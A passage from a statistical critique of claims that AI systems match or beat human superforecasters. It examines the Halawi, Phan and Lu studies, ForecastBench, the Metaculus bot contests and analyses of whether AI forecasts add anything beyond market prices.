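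Halawi and colleagues call the last win significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual convention requires about two. They also acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts on the same question at several dates are not independent. The advantage mostly disappeared on new questions. When the crowd was unsure, the system scored 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246 on the earlier questions (lower is better), but 0.238 against 0.240 on the test questions. Results usually get worse on new questions when researchers pick the conditions because they looked good on earlier ones.

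### A weak crowd and a borrowed one

Hsieh and colleagues compared their system with Manifold, a market where people bet mostly with play money. On April 15, 2024, they collected questions due to resolve within two weeks and kept 201. Their system uses GPT-4o agents that search Google and run small programs, and they combined the forecasts from three runs. The median had a Brier score of 0.169, against 0.172 for the market. The mean was on the right side of 50% for 73.9% of the questions, against 73.8% for the market.

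These leads are tiny. One question out of 201 changes accuracy by half a percentage point, five times the reported lead. The researchers did not report a significance test. The system and the market appear to have been about level, with a good deal of uncertainty either way.

The accuracy of this market also matters. FutureSearch suspects that many of the questions had few traders, because the researchers chose ones that would resolve soon. It also cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus clearly beat Manifold on the same questions. Halawi and colleagues likewise report a worse human crowd score on Manifold (0.200) than on Polymarket (0.127) or Metaculus (0.104), but the questions differed across platforms, and Manifold's may have been harder.

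The timing also favored the AI. The market prices date from April 15, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 13, by which time all of the questions should have resolved. So the test must have been a backtest that relied on Google's date filter to hide four weeks of news.

Lu's study compared AI models with a human crowd that had forecast a different set of questions. Lu tested twelve models on 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, giving them summaries of news articles and combining five forecasts from each model. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135. The crowd score it beat, 0.149, is from Halawi and colleagues, whose 914 questions came from five platforms and mostly from an earlier period. Lu notes that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, but still concludes that the models "have surpassed the level of a human crowd". Halawi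 and colleagues' crowd score for Metaculus alone, 0.104, would have been a more natural comparison, and o3 did worse than that. Neither comparison can establish whether o3 forecasts better than the crowd, because the questions differ in both.

Lu's other conclusion, that o3 was still far behind the experts, rests on comparing a median with an average. Metaculus had paid ten successful forecasters to answer 157 of the questions. Lu gives their Brier score as 0.0225, about a sixth of o3's 0.135. But 0.0225 is the experts' median score over the questions, while o3's score is an average. The experts' average was 0.157.

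A median Brier score is a poor measure of forecasting because it isn't affected by how bad the worst forecasts are, which the Brier score penalizes most. Someone who said 15% on every question would also get a median of 0.0225 (0.15 squared), as long as most of the answers were no. If 40% of the answers were yes, this person's average score would be 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

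On average, o3 looks slightly better than the experts, but the gap is only about one standard error and the two averages cover different questions. On a second set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.138 on 130, again too close to tell which was better. Scoring o3 on only the questions the experts answered would have given a fair comparison.

### Recalibrating only the AI

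Phan and colleagues made the boldest of the six claims with one of the simplest systems, which consisted of two GPT-4o prompts and a basic news search. According to FutureSearch, a Twitter thread announcing that AI can predict the future "at a superhuman level" got more than half a million views in two days. FutureSearch suggests that "superhuman" could reasonably mean that the AI consistently beats the crowd on many randomly selected questions from a good forecasting platform.

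The system did not meet that standard. It beat the crowd only after the researchers had adjusted its forecasts with a formula, and FutureSearch asks whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way. Crowd forecasts usually need such a correction too. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing a different, independent piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but the three pieces of evidence together justify about 93%. Averages and medians of human forecasts therefore tend to be too close to 50%, as language models' forecasts often are.

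The invented example below shows how correcting only one side's forecasts can reverse a result. Some events happen 85% of the time. The AI gives each a 70% chance, and the crowd gives each a 72% chance. The correction is Platt scaling with a = √3 and b = 0, which pushes forecasts away from 50%.

| | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI, uncorrected | 70% | 0.150 |
| Crowd, uncorrected | 72% | 0.144 |
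| AI, corrected | 81% | 0.129 |
| Crowd, corrected | 84% | 0.128 |

The crowd scores better than the AI when both sets of forecasts are corrected and when neither is. The AI scores better only when its corrected forecasts are compared with the crowd's uncorrected ones.

FutureSearch reports that Danny Halawi, lead author of the Berkeley study above, could not reproduce the result on another set of questions. Halawi also doubted that GPT-4o's knowledge stopped at its official cutoff date. If it didn't, the model may have known some of the answers.

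### How answers leak into a backtest

Paleka and colleagues looked for leaks in several published tests and found three main kinds.

A question can reveal its answer just by being in the test, as the one about Queen Elizabeth did. Halawi and colleagues' test included a question on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that test had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a benchmark by Tao and colleagues.

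A forecaster who otherwise scored 0.179 but spotted all of that 3.8% of questions and answered them perfectly would improve by about 0.007. That is a quarter of the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd, so it would not have changed their conclusion. But it would be enough to reverse the ranking of two forecasters who are 0.003 apart. The remedy is to use only questions whose answers would be known by now whatever the outcome.

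The problem is worse when researchers write the questions after the events, from news stories. Paleka and colleagues cite one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that before it was in the news. Even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions in that dataset right by picking up on patterns in how the questions were written.

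Search engines rank old pages by what happened later, as in the "wuhan" search, and they also return pages that contain later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to before October 2024, when the committee announced the prize. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show current material. In *AIA Forecaster*, the Bridgewater researchers describe asking a search service about a company's stock with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. It returned the price for July 2025, apparently from a live price display on the page.

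Phan and colleagues tried to deal with this by filtering out articles that obviously contained later information, but some leaks will get past any such filter. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make the AI look better than it is. Before its update, a discarded page may have contained misleading information that would have made the AI's forecast worse had it read the page at the time.

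The third kind of leak comes from training. OpenAI says GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Biden had met Xi in 2023, it answered that it had no information about such a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date and city for a meeting on November 15, which the governments had announced only a week before. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed. A model's training data cannot include events after its release, so the release date is a safer cutoff than the official one. By that rule, o3, released in April 2025, should not have been tested on questions from 2024.

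Lu checked for leaks through the news articles. For the second set of 130 questions, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened, so they could not contain later information. o3 scored 0.138 on these questions, about the same as its 0.135 on the main set, for which Lu had collected the articles afterward. This suggests that the search results leaked little, but it doesn't rule out leaks from training. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower any system's reported score, but they argue that readers can't tell how much of a score comes from forecasting.

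### The best-supported claim

The Bridgewater system avoided several of these mistakes. Ten AI agents research each question separately, and another agent looks for disagreements between them and searches further to settle them. Platt scaling then adjusts the result. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. On an updated version of the benchmark with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.09, and the two results are probably not independent, since the two sets are likely to share many questions.

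The researchers call the system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues made a similar-sounding claim with 31 questions, but the evidence here is much stronger. The p-value of 0.15 implies a 95% interval for the system's lead that runs from about −0.003 at worst to about 0.010. A margin of 0.01 would be roughly enough to pass an equivalence test, whereas the earlier study needed nearly 0.08. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation leaves out the randomness in the AI's answers and assumes that the questions are independent.

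The system stayed ahead even when the researchers also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts with the correction that suited them best. That correction was almost identical to the AI's (a = 1.72 against 1.73), so the human forecasts needed about as much pushing away from 50%. Without correction, the average of the system's ten forecasts scored 0.1140, slightly worse than the uncorrected superforecasters.

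The score of 0.1076 is probably a little too good. The researchers compared several search services, ways of combining forecasts and corrections on the same questions that they used for the headline result, which tends to make the chosen options look better than they are. When they fitted one of the corrections, Platt scaling, on different questions, the score was 0.1104 and most of the lead over the superforecasters disappeared.

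The other reason is leakage, since the system searched the web in 2025 to answer questions from 2024. The researchers had a language model flag search results that revealed later events, then checked 502 results by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something. As a worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags. This raised the Brier score of a simplified version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. That is reassuring, but the check doesn't account for leaks that the model missed.

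Leaks can have a much larger effect. When the researchers switched the system's underlying model to OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120b, it scored 0.1076 on 1,610 market questions, ahead of the market price at 0.1106. But 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and the researchers called the result "a mirage". With o3, the system scored 0.1258 on the same questions, worse than the market.

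The researchers also ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed by August 26, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always saying 50%. The system's lead over the market was about 0.011. With 64 questions, one forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen adds about 0.013 to the average, so a single mistake of that size that the market did not share would have erased the lead.

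## Have AI systems reached superforecaster level in 2026?

On the kinds of questions forecasting sites ask, the best AI systems of 2026 are about as accurate as groups of top human forecasters, and nobody has shown that they are better overall. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus. ForecastBench compares the newest systems with forecasts superforecasters made in July 2024. Metaculus gives its Pro Forecasters and bots the same new questions each season. ForecastBench produced the headlines, but Metaculus is the better test because nobody has to estimate how the people would have done on questions they never saw.

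### How ForecastBench works

Each ForecastBench round has 250 database questions and 250 market questions. A program writes the database questions from templates. In the round of September 28, 2025, Bastani and colleagues asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The forecaster sees the current figure and can do fairly well by checking how often such figures changed in the past. The market questions are about one-time events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Each set counts for half of the overall score.

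The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about events without a close precedent, while language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates. That is probably right on the whole, but many of the market questions are nearly settled. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores from 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the market price was within 5 points of 0% or 100% for half of the questions.

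The claims of parity all concern the "tournament" leaderboard, where entrants may use any method, including search, fine-tuning and multiple models. Entries wait 50 days for a place on it because earlier rankings are unstable. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to Dominus' account of the institute's analysis. A preliminary leaderboard ranks newcomers on database questions alone, usually after about ten days.

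### The adjusted score and the Brier Index

For a market question, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose a system puts 30% on an event, the market puts 20% on it, and it doesn't happen. The system's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is +0.05. A negative score means the system did better than the market. Database questions have no market price, so their adjustment works like the one in the Dana and Eli example.

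The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the result into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

For market questions, C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool of resolved questions, and adding C puts the adjusted score back on the usual Brier scale. On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets about 50, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. An index of 76 means a typical error of 24 percentage points.

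Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market index using only their resolved questions, so ForecastBench seems to have stopped using the crowd's later forecasts in place of missing answers.

### From a gap of 0.020 to "likely parity"

In October 2025, the best model on the tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Relative to always forecasting 50%, GPT-4.5 had a skill score of 0.60 and the superforecasters had 0.68. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

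Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap between LLMs and superforecasters was 0.017 by January 2026. Outside teams had started to enter, and two of them, Cassi and xAI, tied for second place behind the superforecasters. Cassi used a long pipeline of sub-questions, searches and several models. xAI gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts.

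The institute expected AI to catch up with superforecasters on database questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August, but both happened slightly early. AI systems matched the superforecasters on database questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi's system first moved ahead on June 29, according to Dominus.

On July 16, the institute announced that several systems had likely reached parity overall. It tested each one against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters:

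| Entry | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin 41% of the time. For the other three entries, a lead as large as the observed one would occur about one time in seven. That is too often to prove that the superforecasters are better, but it is slight evidence that they are. They were still in the top row of the table the institute published with the announcement.

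A non-significant difference doesn't show that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and much of the uncertainty comes from the superforecasters' score. That score gives equal weight to 521 database questions and only 57 resolved market questions. The 95% interval for their adjusted market score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, which alone makes their overall score uncertain by about 0.008 in either direction, half the gap in January. All four p-values also depend on the same human forecasts, so if the superforecasters were lucky in July 2024, all four comparisons are biased against the AI systems, and if they were unlucky, the bias favors the AI systems.

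Cassi's lead on market questions is also small. Its adjusted score was −0.022, compared with −0.017 for the superforecasters. Both scores have intervals about 0.035 wide, so the difference of 0.005 is less than half its standard error.

The institute cautions that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, that many of the intervals overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

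### How the superforecasters' score fell without a new forecast

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 on April 9, 2026, to 75.6 on August 10, even though they made no new forecasts in between.

| | April 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average squared error (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
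| Brier Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The index fell because C rose by 37%. Between April and August, many more market questions resolved, and on average the market had done worse on them. The superforecasters' adjusted score, which compares them with the market on their own 57 questions, did not change. But the index adds C to that score before taking the square root, so it fell from 100 × (1 − √0.039) to 100 × (1 − √0.060).

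The change in C also made AI progress look smaller than it was. The best AI system had an index of 75.8 on market questions in April, and Cassi's system had 76.6 in August. Using the April value of C, the 75.8 corresponds to an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market, while Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022. This improvement of 0.024 is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

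Indexes from different months are not comparable. Cassi's 76.6 and the superforecasters' 80.3 were both correct on the day they appeared, but comparing them would make the superforecasters seem far ahead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied on July 24 with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute agrees that this is a problem and lists it as the first caveat in its post.

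The problem is worst for the database questions, because the comparison there relies on older models that share some questions with each side. A model drops out of the difficulty estimate a year after its training data ends, so no single model connects July 2024 with July 2026. The comparison therefore takes at least two steps, and an error in any of them carries over to the final result.

On market questions, the link is the market price, so the comparison has fewer steps. But the method assumes that the markets of 2024 were as hard to beat as those of 2026. They were probably easier, since far more money has come into prediction markets since then. That would make the superforecasters' margin over the market look slightly too large. On the other hand, people can now use AI tools, so a superforecaster in 2026 may well be better than those measured in 2024.

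Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while its own teams discuss and update constantly. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams did better than individuals. "Largely alone" is a bit strong, because Karger and colleagues let the participants read and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through, and the benchmark uses the group's median. The point about updating is fair, but ForecastBench doesn't let the AI systems revise their forecasts either, since it tests one forecast made on one day. A client who follows a crisis for six months needs updated forecasts, and ForecastBench can't show whether AI systems or superforecasters would be better at providing them.

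The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these database questions "in market clothing" and contrasts them with the questions its clients bring, about new geopolitical situations with little data. That description seems to fit the July question, which a forecaster can mostly answer from temperature records, but not the Messi and Ronaldo question, because there is no long history of the two at World Cups to draw on. Dominus' finding that half of the market questions were almost settled is better evidence for Good Judgment's point than either example.

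Differences in which questions forecasters answer can also bias the result. Dominus found that the average entrant does better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure, so a forecaster who answers more of those questions gets an advantage. The superforecasters' mix was nearly neutral, and correcting for it moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Good Judgment also suspects that the top systems mostly adjust the market price given in their instructions. Its evidence for its own side is thin. It reports that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus' professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest, which was true of the results available in July.

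The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment expects such a round to provide up-to-date human forecasts only briefly. That is right if the institute holds only one, because the new forecasts would start going out of date the next day. The company would prefer an ongoing contest on topics nominated by decision makers, with constant updating and an open dashboard.

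### Ten professionals against ten bots

The Metaculus contest avoids most of these problems. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how it worked from January to April 2026. The contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, including some with numeric or multiple-choice answers. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, so the bots could not copy the Pros.

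Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, and then combines their forecasts, taking the median for yes/no questions. It does the same for the ten Pros. The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(probability the bot team gave to the outcome ÷ probability the Pro team gave to it)

so a negative number means that the Pros did better. If the average is −20, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 41% instead of 50%.

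Wilson gives the bot team's average for all six seasons. The Summer 2026 interval below is estimated from the p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Probability given to the outcome, relative to the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
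| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then most of the gap disappeared between one contest and the next. The Pros did not compete in the second half of 2025, so the data can't show whether the bots improved suddenly or steadily over those months.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. The spring result rules out a gap of more than about 5 points in the Pros' favor, while the summer result is consistent with a gap of 6 or 7 points. Both results rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025.

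In the spring results, the Pros did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, which would happen by luck only about one time in a hundred if each side were equally likely to win a question. The bots nearly made up for it in the average score by winning some questions by a lot. This can happen if the Pros are slightly more confident. For example, if the Pros put 95% on an event and the bots put 92%, the Pros gain 3 points on the bots if it happens and lose 47 if it doesn't. The Pros will win most such questions, but whether they come out ahead on average depends on whether the true chance is nearer 95% or 92%.

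The Pros look better when forecasters are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros would have beaten every individual bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts helps the bots more than the Pros, but only if the bots are good. In summer, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

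These bots also differ from the chatbots most people use. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search the news, give a model one standard set of instructions and combine five answers. One such bot finished second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them, using GPT-5.1, finished 18th of 173. Even Alexander, who thinks AI has caught up, puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialized systems.

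### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to any human or bot, with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, near the end of the Summer Cup, a bot called laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the Summer Cup. *The Economist* reported on September 16 that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. Alexander cites that report as evidence that AI equals or beats the top people in the Cup, which is a stronger claim than the report makes. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

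De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls these "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests, but his explanation of why the bots do well is convincing. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour.

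A ranking in the Cup is hard to interpret because many people answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus' simple bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring, which puts it in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, and 33rd of 54 is in the bottom half.

### Why contests flatter their winners

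Luck alone could explain the whole order among Metaculus' ten best bots in spring, and the winner will probably do worse next time. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a spread of less than 6 points, and the uncertainty in each was about 2.2 points. If ten bots were equally good and luck moved their average scores with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the luckiest would finish on average 3.3 points above its true level and the unluckiest 3.3 points below, a spread of almost 7 points. With a hundred equally good bots, the winner's expected luck would rise to 5.4 points.

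Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two people and two bots from the Cup's spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, had dropped to 40th.

Luck also affects the comparison between people and machines, because it favors the side with more entries, which is the people in the Cup and the AI systems on ForecastBench. The superforecasters have one entry on ForecastBench, their median, while Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, and some teams enter several versions of the same system. The best of so many entries is likely to have had some good luck. Dominus thinks it is fair to test Cassi's system without correcting for this, because the institute had singled it out three weeks earlier. But the institute chose it because it was already at the top, probably on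 mostly the same questions, so some of the luck is still in its score.

Contests also reward risk, as in the earlier example of the coin flips. Suppose five questions in a Cup all depend on whether one war breaks out, and the chance is 50%. Most entrants honestly put 50% on each. Someone who puts 90% on each gains 294 points across the five if the war breaks out and loses 805 if it doesn't, an average loss of 255. That is a terrible forecast, but on August 20 only 128 points separated first place from fifth in the Summer Cup. The bet would give a forecaster in fifth place an even chance of taking the lead, so a contestant who cares only about winning should take it.

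Separately built bots can make similar forecasts because they use the same model. In Metaculus' spring survey, the ten best-placed outside bot makers who replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final step, and nine used GPT-5.4. When that model's forecasts lean toward the correct outcomes on a group of linked questions, several bots move up the rankings together. Five bots in the top ten are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent successes would be.

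Metaculus gives linked questions less weight in the bot contest. Without those weights, the same ten bots would still have made the team in spring, so linked questions probably didn't matter much in that selection. Choosing the bot team on separate questions is the more important protection, because whatever luck got the ten bots onto the team does not help them on the questions they share with the Pros.

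Stories of trading profits call for similar caution. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. With bets at fair odds, the chance of making that much by luck is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, so if the story is accurate, the AI almost certainly had a real advantage. But that advantage was over the prices in those markets, many of which may have had few traders. Alexander thinks a good part of it came from speed, since an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced ones.

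### Who makes which claim

| Test | People | AI | Same questions? | What "parity" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, overall | Median of about eight superforecasters per question, July 2024 | The best of hundreds of entries | No | The estimated human lead is small enough to be luck |
| ForecastBench, market questions | The same | Cassi's system | No | Both did slightly better than the market price, by similar margins |
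| Metaculus Pro contest | Ten Pros combined | Ten bots combined, chosen on other questions | Yes | The average difference is close to zero |
| Metaculus Cup | The top of more than a thousand people | The top individual bots | Yes, but entrants can skip some | People and bots share the top places |

Alexander makes the strongest claim. In July he thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance and the people slightly better at everything else. By November he was writing that AI equals or beats the top people on traditional questions. His July claim fits the Metaculus results better. He doesn't sell forecasts, but FutureSearch invited him to try its system and write about it, and much of his July evidence was what founders and forecasters had told him.

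The Forecasting Research Institute claims AI parity with superforecasters only on its own benchmark. A close race brings the institute attention and entrants, but its post has more caveats than most of the coverage that followed.

Metaculus claims that its Pro Forecasters are still ahead of AI by a margin too small to confirm. It has interests on both sides, since it sells the Pros' services and offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes through *FutureEval*. It also published the results that hurt its Pros' reputation, which is a reason to trust the results. Good Judgment has the most to lose if AI matches superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for superforecasters working together with AI, which Good Judgment also sells. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 snapshot is correct. But the Metaculus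 contests have fresh human forecasts, discussion among the Pros and hidden answers, and they also come out close to even.

All of these tests use what Alexander calls traditional questions. He reports that the AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to still put them behind top superforecasters. AI systems can also match top human forecasters and still be wrong. In the summer of 2026, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, a forecast Alexander lists among their failures.

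It is also unclear whether the bots will pull ahead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which nobody can predict. Alexander notes that the trend line puts the bots well ahead by mid-2027, but he leaves open whether the trend will hold and has found no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. A score of −0.26 fits either outcome. Alexander thinks another year will give a good idea of which prediction is right, and two should settle it.

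## Do AI forecasts add anything to the market price?

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any AI model on ForecastBench's market questions, largely by repeating the market price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market prices that ForecastBench includes in the models' instructions. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

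Copying the market price works because the price is usually a good forecast. Dominus calculated that over 3,175 resolved questions, the prices in the instructions had a Brier score of 0.084. An AI that copied them without reading any news would get the same score as one that worked out the same numbers for itself. Those prices are ten days old when the forecasts are due. The prices on the due date scored 0.077, so an AI could do better by looking up the current price, still without forecasting anything.

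A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the AI copied it, though. Half of the market questions are nearly settled, and any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on most of those. When prices range so widely, the correlation can also be very high despite some disagreement. If the prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, and the AI's forecasts differ from them by random amounts with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the correlation will still be 0.994.

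Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine were above 0.99. Outside teams don't publish their instructions, so it's unclear whether an outside system with such a high correlation used the price in the question file, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar number independently. For GPT-4.5, the exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

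### The same model with and without the price

An experiment is more informative than a correlation, and ForecastBench provides one by running its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the instructions and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and the price helped in 29 of the 30 runs.

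Without the market price, these models did little better on market questions than always forecasting 50%. They were also bare models, and most could not search for news, so this is weak evidence about the systems at the top of the leaderboard.

The 68.1 looks like a big improvement until you work out what a copier would get. The older price in the instructions does worse than the due-date price by 0.0076, so that is the copier's adjusted score. With C at 0.0769, the copier's Brier Index is

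100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

On average, the models' changes to the market's forecast made it slightly worse. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 had an index of 70.93 or lower. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, is designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries. The two lowest p-values for beating the market were Cassi's, at 0.004, and the superforecasters', at 0.017. Under this correction, a p-value of 0.004 would be significant only if at least 43 entries had one that low.

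The number of entries significantly worse than the market rose from 437 to 442 after the correction. This is probably not a mistake, because when most entries are clearly worse, the correction counts p-values up to about 0.042 as significant, while the uncorrected test used 0.025 in each direction.

A more serious problem is that Dominus describes the 442 entries as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the price on the due date. No entrant had that price in its instructions. An entry that copied the older price would have an adjusted score of +0.0076 and, with enough questions, could count as one of the 442. The 204 of 273 is the fairer count of entries that failed to improve on the price they were shown.

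Dominus is a pseudonym, so nobody can check the analyst's interests or record. But most of the post's claims don't depend on trusting the analyst, because the post links to its code, uses public data and reproduces ForecastBench's published numbers. It also lists nine limitations.

### Why subtracting the price doesn't change the ranking

A benchmark could try to reward original forecasting by subtracting each forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so that a copier gets zero. If everyone answers the same questions, this leaves the ranking exactly as it was:

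lead over the market = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

When forecasters answer the same questions, the market's score is the same for all of them, so subtracting each forecaster's score from it doesn't change their ranking. If the market has a score of 0.08 and three forecasters have 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12, their leads over the market are −0.01, −0.02 and −0.04, which puts them in the same order. When forecasters answer different questions, the order can change, but only because some of them got easier questions.

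The subtraction still helps because it shows whether anyone has beaten the market. Dominus recommends drawing the copier's score as a line on the leaderboard, which seems sensible and would take almost no work.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) checked the algebra on 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and the best of 130 AI entries had a worse score of 0.100. That entry was GPT-4o with the price in its instructions, and 14 of the top 15 entries had the price. A ranking by lead over the market would have put GPT-4o first because it stayed closest to the price, even though its changes made the forecasts less accurate.

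### The gain in fit

A better way to measure what a forecaster adds is to see how much the best combination of its forecasts and the market price improves on the price alone. Vaticinus fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and a second that uses both the price and the AI's forecast. The gain in fit is the improvement in the log score from the first formula to the second.

If the market had put 20% on all 100 questions in the earlier example, adding forecaster A's forecasts to the price would improve the log score from 0.500 to 0.468, a gain of 0.032 nats. Adding B's forecasts, which are A's multiplied by three, would give the same gain because the fitting rescales them. A forecaster who copied the market's 20% would add nothing.

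B's forecasts were very poor as stated, with a Brier score of 0.35, so the gain in fit can't replace the Brier score. The gain in fit shows whether a forecaster has information missing from the market price, while the Brier score shows whether its probabilities can be used as they are. Vaticinus recommends reporting both.

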